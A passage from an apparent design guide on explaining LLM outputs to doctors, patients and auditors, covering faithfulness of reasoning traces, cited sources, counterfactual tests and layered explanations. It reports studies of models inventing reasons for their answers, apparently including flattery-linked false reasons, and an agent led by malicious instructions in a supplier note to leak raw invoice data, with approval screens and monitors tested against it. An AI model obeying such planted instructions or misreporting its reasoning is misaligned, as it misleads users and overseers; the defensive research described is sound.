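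Developers of closed models often hide the reasoning trace and show a model-written summary of it instead. Hao and colleagues had to leave closed models out of their study because the traces were not public. A summary is easier to read, but a factor can be lost when the model writes the trace or when another model summarizes it. Without the trace, nobody outside the company can measure what the summary leaves out. A cardiologist can use a summary as a list of considerations to check. An auditor needs the full trace, or a statement that the supplier withholds it. Neither suits a frightened patient. The next section covers how the length of a trace affects readers.

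### Reasons the model writes afterwards

Users can also ask the assistant why it gave an answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the reply does not explain the mechanism behind the answer. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when a user asks for a reason, it predicts more text in the same way. An account of the mechanism would draw on the training data, the model's parameters, or its activations, which are the numbers it computed while producing the first answer. Sarkar holds that the model can't inspect these when it writes the reason, so the reason can't report them. Asking for the answer and the reason in one prompt may improve the answer, but the reason still isn't grounded in them.

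Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and available in legal databases.

Thought Injection reproduced the same failure in an experiment. After planting the sentence, Hao and colleagues asked each model why it had not mentioned Einstein. When the planted reason was mild, Qwen3-8B gave it as its own in 14% of replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 35% and Qwen3-235B in 71%. When the reason was extreme, the rates fell to 1%, 5% and 18%. Other replies gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

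The rates are low partly because a reply counted only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. There were also 30,000 follow-up replies, as many as there were injected runs, so they seem to include runs in which the model had kept the item and had no omission to explain. That would lower the rates for DeepSeek-R1 most, since it kept the item most often.

Even so, Sarkar's conclusion is too strong if it means that these reasons carry no information about the model. Within one conversation, a model computes each new token partly from internal states that it computed for earlier ones, so some information about the first answer can reach the reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether any does. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from datasets on heart disease, income, moral dilemmas and other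 subjects. Other AI models then tried to predict how the first model would answer the second case in a pair, with and without its explanation of the first. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from another model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

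However, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations that help on average can therefore be badly wrong in a particular case, and the researchers did not show that doctors could use them as well as the AI predictors did.

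Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, share most of Sarkar's doubts but think the text can be useful as an argument for a person to evaluate. For example, a medical assistant could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Sarkar agrees that such text can support decisions and critical thinking. Someone who asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula mainly needs to know what the formula does, and an account of how the model works internally could distract them.

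Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to conflict with this advice. The two positions are compatible if the text makes claims only about the patient. "Chronic kidney disease can keep troponin high for months" is useful to the cardiologist whatever produced the suggestion, because it is true and easy to check. The usefulness of "I took her kidney disease into account" depends on how the suggestion was produced, which the cardiologist can't easily check. The patient can check neither sentence, so a doctor should vouch for any argument she receives.

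### Cited sources

A cited source gives the reader something outside the model to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of sources and explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their first study, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. They judged its answers by the explanations, the sources, and whether the statements contradicted each other. The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States.

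Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each came with a prepared response from an imaginary assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. A response could include an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. This is probably why participants who saw neither an explanation nor sources agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The last column below is the average over right and wrong answers.

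| Added to Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants.

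The best choice depends on how often the system is right. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 80% of the time, they would be correct in about 65% of cases with sources alone and 69% with both. They would still accept fewer wrong answers with sources alone, which may matter more when an error could harm a patient.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave figures that put Brazil's population at about half of South America's (213 million of 430 million). Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, a designer who uses a second LLM to polish explanations should check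 that it doesn't remove contradictions, because readers can use them to spot wrong answers.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. This difference may arise because more careful people click more. Theta's sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues point to research in which LLM search tools cited pages that did not support their statements. Such sources could increase trust without protecting people from wrong answers.

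Kim and colleagues use "explanation" for details that support an answer, whether or not those details describe how the model reached it. Many participants in the think-aloud study assumed that explanations do describe this. Some took a citation as a sign that the answer came from the cited page, but a model can produce a claim from its training and attach a suitable reference. A log of the documents that the system retrieved is better evidence for an auditor, although it shows only which documents the model received, and the model may not have used them all.

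Readers given a link to a whole paper also have to do a lot of searching. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that uses an LLM to split both the answer and the source papers into separate claims and match them. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim and evidence from a paper. The interface also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations don't show. The matching is imperfect. When the researchers tested the extraction step on two existing datasets, it recovered 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other.

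In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two LLM drafts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. Average trust in the LLM was significantly lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. Reliance hardly differed, at 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, on a scale where 1 means the person left the draft unchanged. Participants also found PaperTrail significantly less usable.

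Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to process a new question. One participant wrote that the time limit had led them to depend on the AI more and check less, a problem that would be familiar in an emergency department. The study counted how many words people changed, not how many errors they caught, so someone who checked a paragraph and found it correct would have scored the same as someone who never read it. The study therefore can't show whether the lower trust was better calibrated.

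### Counterfactuals and attributions

A counterfactual can establish whether the kidney disease affected the suggestion, which sources and written reasons can't, but only if it comes from a real test. The hospital runs the assistant on a copy of the record without the kidney disease and compares the two suggestions. If the assistant normally takes the disease into account, removing it should make a heart attack look more likely. If nothing changes, the assistant's claim that it considered the disease is doubtful.

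The designer could instead ask the model which change would have altered its answer, but models are poor at this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) says that such a change should flip the model's prediction, be small, and involve the evidence that people consider relevant. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between the first two standards. Models easily flipped the prediction by making large changes, such as replacing a sick patient with an entirely healthy one, but these changes reveal almost nothing. Smaller changes were less likely to work. The system should therefore run the model on the changed input, to check that the answer changes, before showing the counterfactual to a reader.

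Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an LLM can give different answers to the same input, and that removing a comma can sometimes change the result. One run with the kidney disease in the input and one without it are therefore weak evidence that the disease affected the answer. The designer needs many runs of each version, along with runs in which only the wording changes, to find out how much the answer varies for other reasons.

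The changed record also has to make medical sense. Deleting "chronic kidney disease" from the list of diagnoses leaves in place the blood tests and prescriptions that imply it. Mayne and colleagues avoided impossible records by pairing real ones that differed in at most two features. A hospital could do the same with old cases if it has enough similar patients.

Cardiologists and patients can both use a tested counterfactual, such as "the suggestion would have been the same without your kidney disease", because understanding it requires no knowledge of AI. It may also partly provide what the EU court described in the Dun & Bradstreet case, an account of how different data would have changed the result. But it covers only one change to one record, and kidney disease might change the same assistant's suggestion for a patient with a higher troponin.

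Feature and token attributions score many parts of the input at once. A method might remove words from the record and measure how the prediction changes, or fit a simple model that imitates the LLM on similar inputs, as LIME does. A developer could use the scores to find a stray influence, such as the old "halve metformin" note in the earlier example. An auditor with technical help could look for the same influence across hundreds of records.

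Attributions have several limits with LLMs. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that they require a lot of computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Tests that remove words also tend to treat each part of the input as if it contributed separately. In the heart case, the meaning of a troponin of 45 depends on whether the patient has kidney disease, so separate scores for the two can miss this relation. Removing words may also leave so many gaps that the model refuses to answer, and some models still predict a film review's sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. Raw scores are of little use to a patient, and a later section covers attempts to turn them into prose.

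### Readings of the model's internals

Developers with access to a model's parameters and activations can look for the cause more directly. Finding a trace of kidney disease in the activations would show that the model represented it. To show that this representation affected the suggestion, developers also have to change something inside the model and see whether the suggestion changes.

In their study of hints, Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate layers into words, to follow ideas related to the hint through the computation, including ideas that never appeared in the written trace. They then used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that some of the hint's influence reached the answer through traces that did not mention it. For a hospital, this means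 that a trace could carry the effect of a misleading note without mentioning the note.

Another method makes a model unlearn one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For one small Llama model, Zaman and Srivastava found that unlearning a step changed the answer in at least half of the traces they could test this way, although all of those traces had failed the hint test. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a less invasive approach, in which researchers repeatedly restart a trace from different points and see which sentences shift the final answers. A developer could use this approach to check whether the sentence about kidney disease in the assistant's trace affected the answer.

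While a model was making up reasons for leaving out Einstein and other items, Hao and colleagues compared its activations with patterns that earlier research had associated with flattery, dishonesty and malice. The match was strongest for flattery, with correlations up to 0.56. This doesn't establish that flattery caused the false reasons, because the researchers didn't change the pattern and observe the result. They also examined only the smallest of their three models.

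These methods can supply causal evidence, but mainly to specialists. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider the complexity of such work a barrier for anyone without advanced expertise. The experiments above used exam questions and lists, often with models far smaller than a commercial assistant, so their results may not apply to long patient records. A hospital that rents a closed model can't run most of these methods itself. Its auditor can ask the supplier to test whether a specific factor, such as kidney disease, influences the model's output, and to report the method, the number of cases, the failures and the conclusion, since an activation chart alone would give the auditor little to act on.

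### Labelling each part of the explanation

A fluent paragraph can mix a lab value, a guideline, an argument and an invented account of the model's thinking, and the reader can't tell which is which. Sarkar suggests that a system asked to explain itself should state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer and make clear that these are not an explanation. Designers could extend this idea by labelling each part of an explanation with the kind of evidence behind it. This is a proposal, and users may ignore the labels as they ignored Theta's sources.

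| Label | What it covers | What the reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| From the record | Values and notes copied from the patient's file, with dates | The file contains this fact |
| From a source | A claim with a link to the supporting passage | The source supports the claim, whether or not it influenced the suggestion |
| Assistant's argument | Reasons that the model wrote about the case | These are points to weigh, not an account of how the suggestion arose |
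| Model's trace, or summary of it | Text that the model wrote before answering | This may have shaped the answer and may omit what mattered most |
| Tested | Repeated runs with changed inputs, attributions or changes inside the model | The suggestion responds in this way to this particular change |

The assistant's line was "I took her chronic kidney disease into account, and the troponin still points to a heart attack." With labels and an invented test result, the cardiologist would read:

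- From the record: Troponin 45 ng/L today. Chronic kidney disease.
- From a source: Kidney disease can keep troponin high without a heart attack (chest-pain guideline, linked passage).
- Assistant's argument: Her chest pain makes a heart attack more likely than kidney disease alone.
- Tested: The assistant suggested a heart attack in 19 of 20 runs with the kidney disease in the record, and in 19 of 20 without it.

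The explanation no longer includes the words "I took her chronic kidney disease into account" because the test doesn't support them. The cardiologist now has a specific reason to wait for the second troponin result before relying on the suggestion. If the hospital has not run such a test, the last line should read "Not tested: whether her kidney disease affected this suggestion."

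## Dividing the explanation into layers

The hospital could show the cardiologist much more than the four labelled lines about kidney disease. It also has the patient's full record, the chest-pain guideline, 40 test runs and perhaps a reasoning trace of several pages. The cardiologist can't read all of that while treating a patient in pain, so the designer has to decide how many layers to make, what appears by default, what opens the rest, and what must never be hidden.

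### What the first layer has to contain

Any fact that could change what the reader does belongs in the first layer, because designers can't count on people to open the others. The patient's kidney disease should appear there because knowing about it could persuade the cardiologist to wait for the second troponin result. The assistant's version number wouldn't affect that decision, so it can go in a later layer for the auditor.

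In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a US lender and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

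Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid. They looked at the predictions more often than other participants did but avoided the explanations, especially when they knew that these might involve race and gender. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. Participants who learned from the explanations that the AI penalized non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override it. Staff at a hospital that rewards short waiting times might likewise avoid a link labelled "Reasons to wait".

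People also misjudge when an explanation would help them. In a second experiment, participants saw a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. Then they learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, they could now disregard it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the logic.

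A cardiologist could make the same mistake. Suppose the family doctor says on the phone that the patient's troponin was 44 in the spring. Checking whether the assistant considered her kidney disease is now more important, but the cardiologist may feel less need to do it. The screen can show the connection with a line such as "If you know of an earlier high troponin, this suggestion may be wrong."

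Other studies suggest readers miss information they have to open. Most participants in the experiment with Theta, the imaginary assistant, never clicked on a source. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence. It recommends layers for people who are tired or short of time, such as staff working consecutive shifts. *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* describes a study in which some participants got information about an AI system by asking questions. They criticized the system more specifically and felt more in control, but they investigated only what they already suspected. Similarly, a cardiologist who hasn't thought of kidney disease has little reason to open a panel called "Other causes".

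However, limiting the first layer to relevant information is safer than making it as short as possible. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they read news articles with labels about the use of AI. One-line labels led to longer fixations and more eye movements, while detailed labels did not add to the burden on readers. A plausible reason is that the short labels left readers wondering what the AI had done. A label such as "AI-assisted diagnosis" at the top of a hospital screen could have the same effect. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), an observational study of real conversations, warns that a general instruction to "be concise" could remove material that people need to understand something unfamiliar.

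Almost any fact could change somebody's decision in some case, so the designer also needs a way to choose. One way is to give several cardiologists the same old cases with and without a particular fact. If the fact changes what some of them would do, it goes in the first layer. Some kinds of information should stay visible in any case:

- the strongest fact against the output
- missing information that could change the decision
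- a check that failed, or that nobody ran
- a consequence that is hard to reverse, and the time left to prevent it
- a way to refuse the output or reach a responsible person

### Why a reasoning trace makes a poor first layer

Many chat products show a reasoning trace, or a summary of one, above the answer. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's performance and their judgement of that performance. The 559 participants, all in the United States, were given ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem before answering.

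One group of 187 people saw only the chatbot's answer. Another 183 saw its full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The remaining 189 saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models scored 5 out of 10, so anyone who copied every answer would also have scored 5.

| What people saw | Model | Average score out of 10 | Average estimate of own score | Average overestimate | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
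|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | GPT-5 | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| Full trace, with the answer behind a button | gpt-oss-20b | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 |
| Summary and answer | GPT-5 | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 |

People who saw the full trace solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI significantly more than the group that saw none. Every group overestimated its score. The three groups' estimates were nearly the same, so the overestimate was largest in the full-trace group because its scores were lower.

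The reasoning also did not help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On a 100-point scale, they were only 5 to 7 points more confident in the right ones, with no significant difference between the groups. The groups also rated their workload similarly, so a designer who had asked users only about workload would have missed the drop in scores.

Participants' descriptions suggest how the traces may have done harm. In the full-trace group, 35% described the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out an answer before comparing it with the model's. About one in ten people with the full trace found it a burden, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

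The lower scores with full traces are hard to interpret for two reasons. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but they may have written differently or made different mistakes. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers expected this to encourage independent thought, which would make the lower scores more striking. But it could also have lowered the scores of people who took their answer from the middle of a trace, which may include options the model later rejects.

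The comparison between the summary and answer-only groups is cleaner because both used GPT-5. The summary increased trust without improving scores, which was unhelpful because half of the model's answers were wrong. The summary group also took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, although it spent some of the extra time on questions about the reasoning.

The study did not include a trace that users can expand, which is how ChatGPT usually presents its reasoning, so it can't show whether a trace does harm in a lower layer, where fewer people would read it and only by choice. The results still give designers a reason to keep the trace out of the first layer and to avoid treating a summary of it as a safety feature.

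A bare recommendation may be safer than one with reasons. Research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals found that people may make worse decisions when an AI explains its recommendation (reported in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). For the cardiologist, the first layer can leave out the assistant's argument for diagnosing a heart attack and list facts to check instead.

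### What progressive disclosure saves

The usual argument for progressive disclosure is that it saves people effort without withholding information. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested this with 32 people. The explanations described the data behind an AI system, including how its developers collected the data and what it contained. They were either summaries or detailed versions, and were shown either all at once or in sections that opened on demand.

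Participants who saw detailed explanations reported more trust in the system, judged it fairer and felt that they understood it better. They also reported a higher mental load, but preferred the detail anyway. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce that load. It did make people feel that they had learned more. (A project page about the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), gives a different account of the load and preference results, which conflicts with the published paper.)

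With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest reduction in load. Load also had limited room to fall. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt report that it averaged only 3.5 out of 7 even with the detailed explanations. A tired doctor with several patients might benefit more.

But the result also makes sense, because a person who opens every section has as much to read as before. Layers save reading only when people leave some of them closed, and people get no help from the layers they don't open. So what goes in the first layer matters more than how the other layers open.

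Anik and Bunt also saw people read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlook others, possibly because they were looking for support for their first impressions. The summaries sometimes left people uncertain. The researchers warn that too little detail may prevent people from thinking critically about a system, although doubt can be the right response to an unreliable one. Their study can't show whether the participants' uncertainty was warranted, because participants made no real decisions and the researchers found it hard to score how well people understood the system.

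None of these experiments compared two layers with three or four, so the number has to be based on what readers need to do. Someone using the assistant may need to make a decision, check a reason or reconstruct what happened. That suggests three layers for the cardiologist and the auditor, while many patients may need only two. Springer and Whittaker's proposed sequence had more stages, but each extra stage gives readers another chance to stop before reaching something important.

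The reader can open a layer with a click, or the system can open it when something is wrong. A click is enough for background. But if the assistant finds two conflicting weights in a patient's record and is about to suggest a dose, it should show both without waiting for a click. Each label should show what the reader would miss by not clicking, so a cardiologist should see "Could kidney disease explain the troponin?" rather than "More details".

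### Making the detail easier to check

People who open the detail may still have trouble finding a mistake in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of presenting the same solutions to school mathematics problems. One was ordinary text. The other three were text with highlights that readers could step through, a version that looked like computer code, and a graph with a box for each quantity and lines for the calculations between them. These three kept the problem and a summary of its figures beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour.

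The researchers analysed results from 125 undergraduates, each of whom checked ten solutions in one format. Nine of the ten contained a deliberate error. Participants judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text, 80.6% with the stepped text, 82.5% with the code and 85.6% with the graph. They did significantly better with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text, but the three did not differ significantly from one another.

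These percentages are less impressive than they look, because nine out of ten solutions were wrong. Someone who rejected all of them without reading would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. A better measure is how often people found the step that contained the error, which is harder to guess. They found it 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 85.2% with the graph.

The average time per problem was 64.7 seconds with ordinary text and 57.9 with the graph, but no pairwise difference was significant. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake. The study doesn't show which feature helped, since the interactive formats changed several things at once. It also doesn't show how often people would reject correct solutions, because each person saw only one.

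The hospital could easily borrow the layout. When the cardiologist opens the reasons, the lab results should stay on screen beside them, with the troponin and kidney values marked in the same colours in both places. The benefit may be smaller because medical reasoning is less exact than arithmetic, but the cardiologist would still not have to scroll between a claim and the number it depends on.

### Layers for an agent that acts

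An AI agent that can send files, change records or book appointments often stops to ask a person for approval. That person needs to know what the agent is about to do and what the consequences will be, so it makes sense to show this first, then the plan, then the full log.

Current products rarely start with the consequences. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Among the paper's 290 reports about agents and files, problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told them too little. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described paying less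 attention to permission requests as they became familiar.

An action can look harmless even to someone who reads the approval request carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

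Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
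| Those details, the user's original rules and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction and stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It highlighted the supporting log entries and left the user to judge whether the agent had violated the restriction.

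Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, this arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points between the last two screens, but the 95% interval ranged from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. A single sentence may be too short for such cases, and a small diagram of how the file was created might work better.

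In normal use, unsafe requests would be much rarer than in this experiment, and people would probably get used to approving. Even in the experiment, people using the best screen approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tested an automatic gate that blocked an action if it broke the rules or if evidence was missing. With one agent, the gate reduced the malicious runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Such a gate can stop the clear cases and leave people with fewer but harder decisions.

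The first layer also needs a trustworthy source. An agent that has followed malicious instructions may describe its work misleadingly, just as a model can give a false reason for its answer. Hossain and colleagues based the consequence on a separate record of what the agent did to each file. That record is also imperfect. In 120 test cases that broke the rules, their monitor raised a correct alert in 107, missed the violation in seven and lacked the evidence to decide in six. The first layer should show when the evidence is incomplete.

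The plan comes next, and people can use it to correct an agent before it starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. But when Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*, six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or skipped past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result later. One said reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes.

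Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that divides an agent's plan into layers. It keeps the scope, assumptions, main decisions and tests visible, and collapses the lists of edits and commands that only the agent needs. Each assumption has a note of what supports it, such as a file the agent has read, an outside source, a test it will run later, or nothing. After drafting the plan, the agent rereads it for assumptions it used but did not state.

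In a study with 16 developers, Waypoint led people to comment more on what the software should do and how to test it, and less on how the plan was presented. They reported feeling more in control and more willing to accept the agent's intended work, and they spent longer reviewing it. The longer review is encouraging, but greater willingness to accept the work is good only if the plans were sound. A designer can conclude little from it without a count of the mistakes people caught.

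The full log lets people reconstruct what the agent did, but few will read it unprompted. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes putting a short account above it. Before reporting to the user, the agent reviews any tool failures and any changes it made to the task. It also reviews the limits of its results after carrying out a plan, or once it has made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes (the designer can change these thresholds). For example, the agent might report that it couldn't open one of 12 invoices and left it out of the total. Because the agent writes this account itself, each statement should link to the log entry that supports it.

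Suppose the hospital assistant can also book procedures and displays the prompt "Book angiography room 2 for 14:50?" The first layer should add that the booking is 20 minutes before the second troponin result is due, that the dye may harm the patient's kidneys, and that staff can cancel until 14:40. The plan would show that the booking was based on an assumed heart attack and used the first free slot. The log would list the records the assistant opened and the requests it sent to the booking system.

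### Three layers for the cardiologist

The cardiologist's explanation can now take the following form, with invented details. The first layer appears with the suggestion and stays on screen:

- **Suggestion:** Heart attack, not confirmed.
- **Against it:** She has chronic kidney disease, which can keep troponin high without a heart attack. In our tests, removing the disease from her record did not change the suggestion.
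- **Results:** Troponin 45 ng/L at 14:10 (normal is below 14). ECG without ST elevation.
- **Missing:** This hospital has no earlier troponin result for her. The assistant can't search other hospitals' records.
- **Next:** Second troponin due at 15:10. A clear change would point towards a heart attack, and a steady value towards kidney disease.

Buttons below these lines let the cardiologist reject the suggestion or call a senior colleague. The original message contained only the suggestion and the two test results. The new lines give the cardiologist a reason to doubt the suggestion, something to ask the family doctor, and a time when they will know more.

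The second layer consists of three links, each of which opens beside the lab results:

- **Could kidney disease explain the troponin?** Her kidney function over the past two years, the guideline passage, and the arguments on both sides.
- **What points to a heart attack?** Her symptoms and when they began, the ECG itself, and her other risk factors.
- **How did we test the suggestion?** The assistant suggested a heart attack in 19 of 20 runs with the kidney disease in the record and in 19 of 20 without it. The page also lists the blood tests and prescriptions that the testers removed along with the diagnosis.

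The third layer is the complete record of the suggestion. It contains the text the assistant received, the documents it retrieved, the model version, all 40 test runs, and the reasoning trace (or a statement that the supplier withholds it). The cardiologist will seldom need this layer during a shift, but the auditor will start there six months later and will also want to know which layers the cardiologist opened.

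A cardiologist should check the content and order of the first layer before the hospital uses it. The layer also has to change with the situation. At 15:10 the second result replaces the line about waiting. If the patient's condition worsens before then, the screen should no longer show that there is time to wait.

### Signs that the layers have failed

Some faults appear only once people use the explanation. The signs below are a working list for designers, drawn partly from the experiments above.

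| Sign | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| People who open the second layer reverse their decision far more often than people who don't | The second layer contains a decisive fact | Move that fact to the first layer |
| Nearly everyone opens the same link | Readers need its content to decide | Show it by default |
| People open the detail equally often for right and wrong output | The first layer gives no clue about when to check | Name the specific conflict or gap |
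| Trust rises but decisions don't improve | The explanation persuades people without helping them judge | Replace arguments with facts that readers can check |
| People approve everything within seconds, including unsafe requests planted as a test | Approval has become a habit | Ask less often and block clear violations automatically |
| People reject safe and unsafe requests alike | The warnings are too general | State the consequence of each request |
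| People ask the system for a shorter version | The first layer includes material that they don't need | Move background down |
| The layers contradict each other | The system wrote them separately | Build all layers from the same evidence |

The first sign can mislead, because people who open the second layer may already be more careful. The designer can check by opening that layer automatically for a random half of users. If those users make different decisions from the rest, the second layer contains something that belongs in the first.

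Faster reviews don't prove success either. Hossain and colleagues cite research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new interface helped people find errors in agents' traces more quickly but also increased their false confidence. A cardiologist who spends ten seconds less on each suggestion may have found the important fact sooner or stopped looking for it.

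## Writing narrative templates and checking the text they produce

The cardiologist's layers are mostly short lines and links, which suit someone who reads test results all day. The patient needs connected sentences about what is happening to her and what she can decide. An LLM can write them, but if it writes each explanation from scratch, it may leave out her kidney disease or tell her that she is having a heart attack when nobody has confirmed it. A narrative template reduces this risk by fixing the text's content, order, tone and cautions.

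The designer also decides what to leave to the model. For this patient, the template could require the second sentence to make clear that the diagnosis is unconfirmed, and a program could copy the time of the next blood test from her record. The model could then word the explanation that heart attacks and kidney disease both raise troponin. It should not determine the numbers, the times, the responsible doctor's name, or whether a fact counts for or against a diagnosis.

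### Splitting a prediction into contributions

In most experiments on narrative templates, the LLM puts the output of SHAP into words. SHAP usually explains statistical models that make predictions from a table of inputs. It divides the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one person into a contribution from each input.

Suppose the hospital also has a small risk calculator that estimates the probability of a heart attack from troponin, kidney disease and the ECG. Its average estimate is 20%, and its estimate for this patient is 28%. The invented figures below show what it would estimate from only some of her results.

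| What the calculator knows | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Troponin | 50% |
| Kidney disease | 22% |
| ECG | 14% |
| Troponin and kidney disease | 34% |
| Troponin and ECG | 44% |
| Kidney disease and ECG | 16% |
| All three | 28% |

The effect of kidney disease depends on when the calculator learns about it. Before the troponin result, it raises the estimate by 2 points, because people with kidney disease have more heart attacks. After the troponin result, it lowers the estimate by 16 points, because it offers another reason for the high value. Three inputs can arrive in six orders, and kidney disease comes before troponin in half of them. SHAP takes the average over all six:

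contribution of kidney disease = (3 × 2 − 3 × 16) ÷ 6 = −7 points

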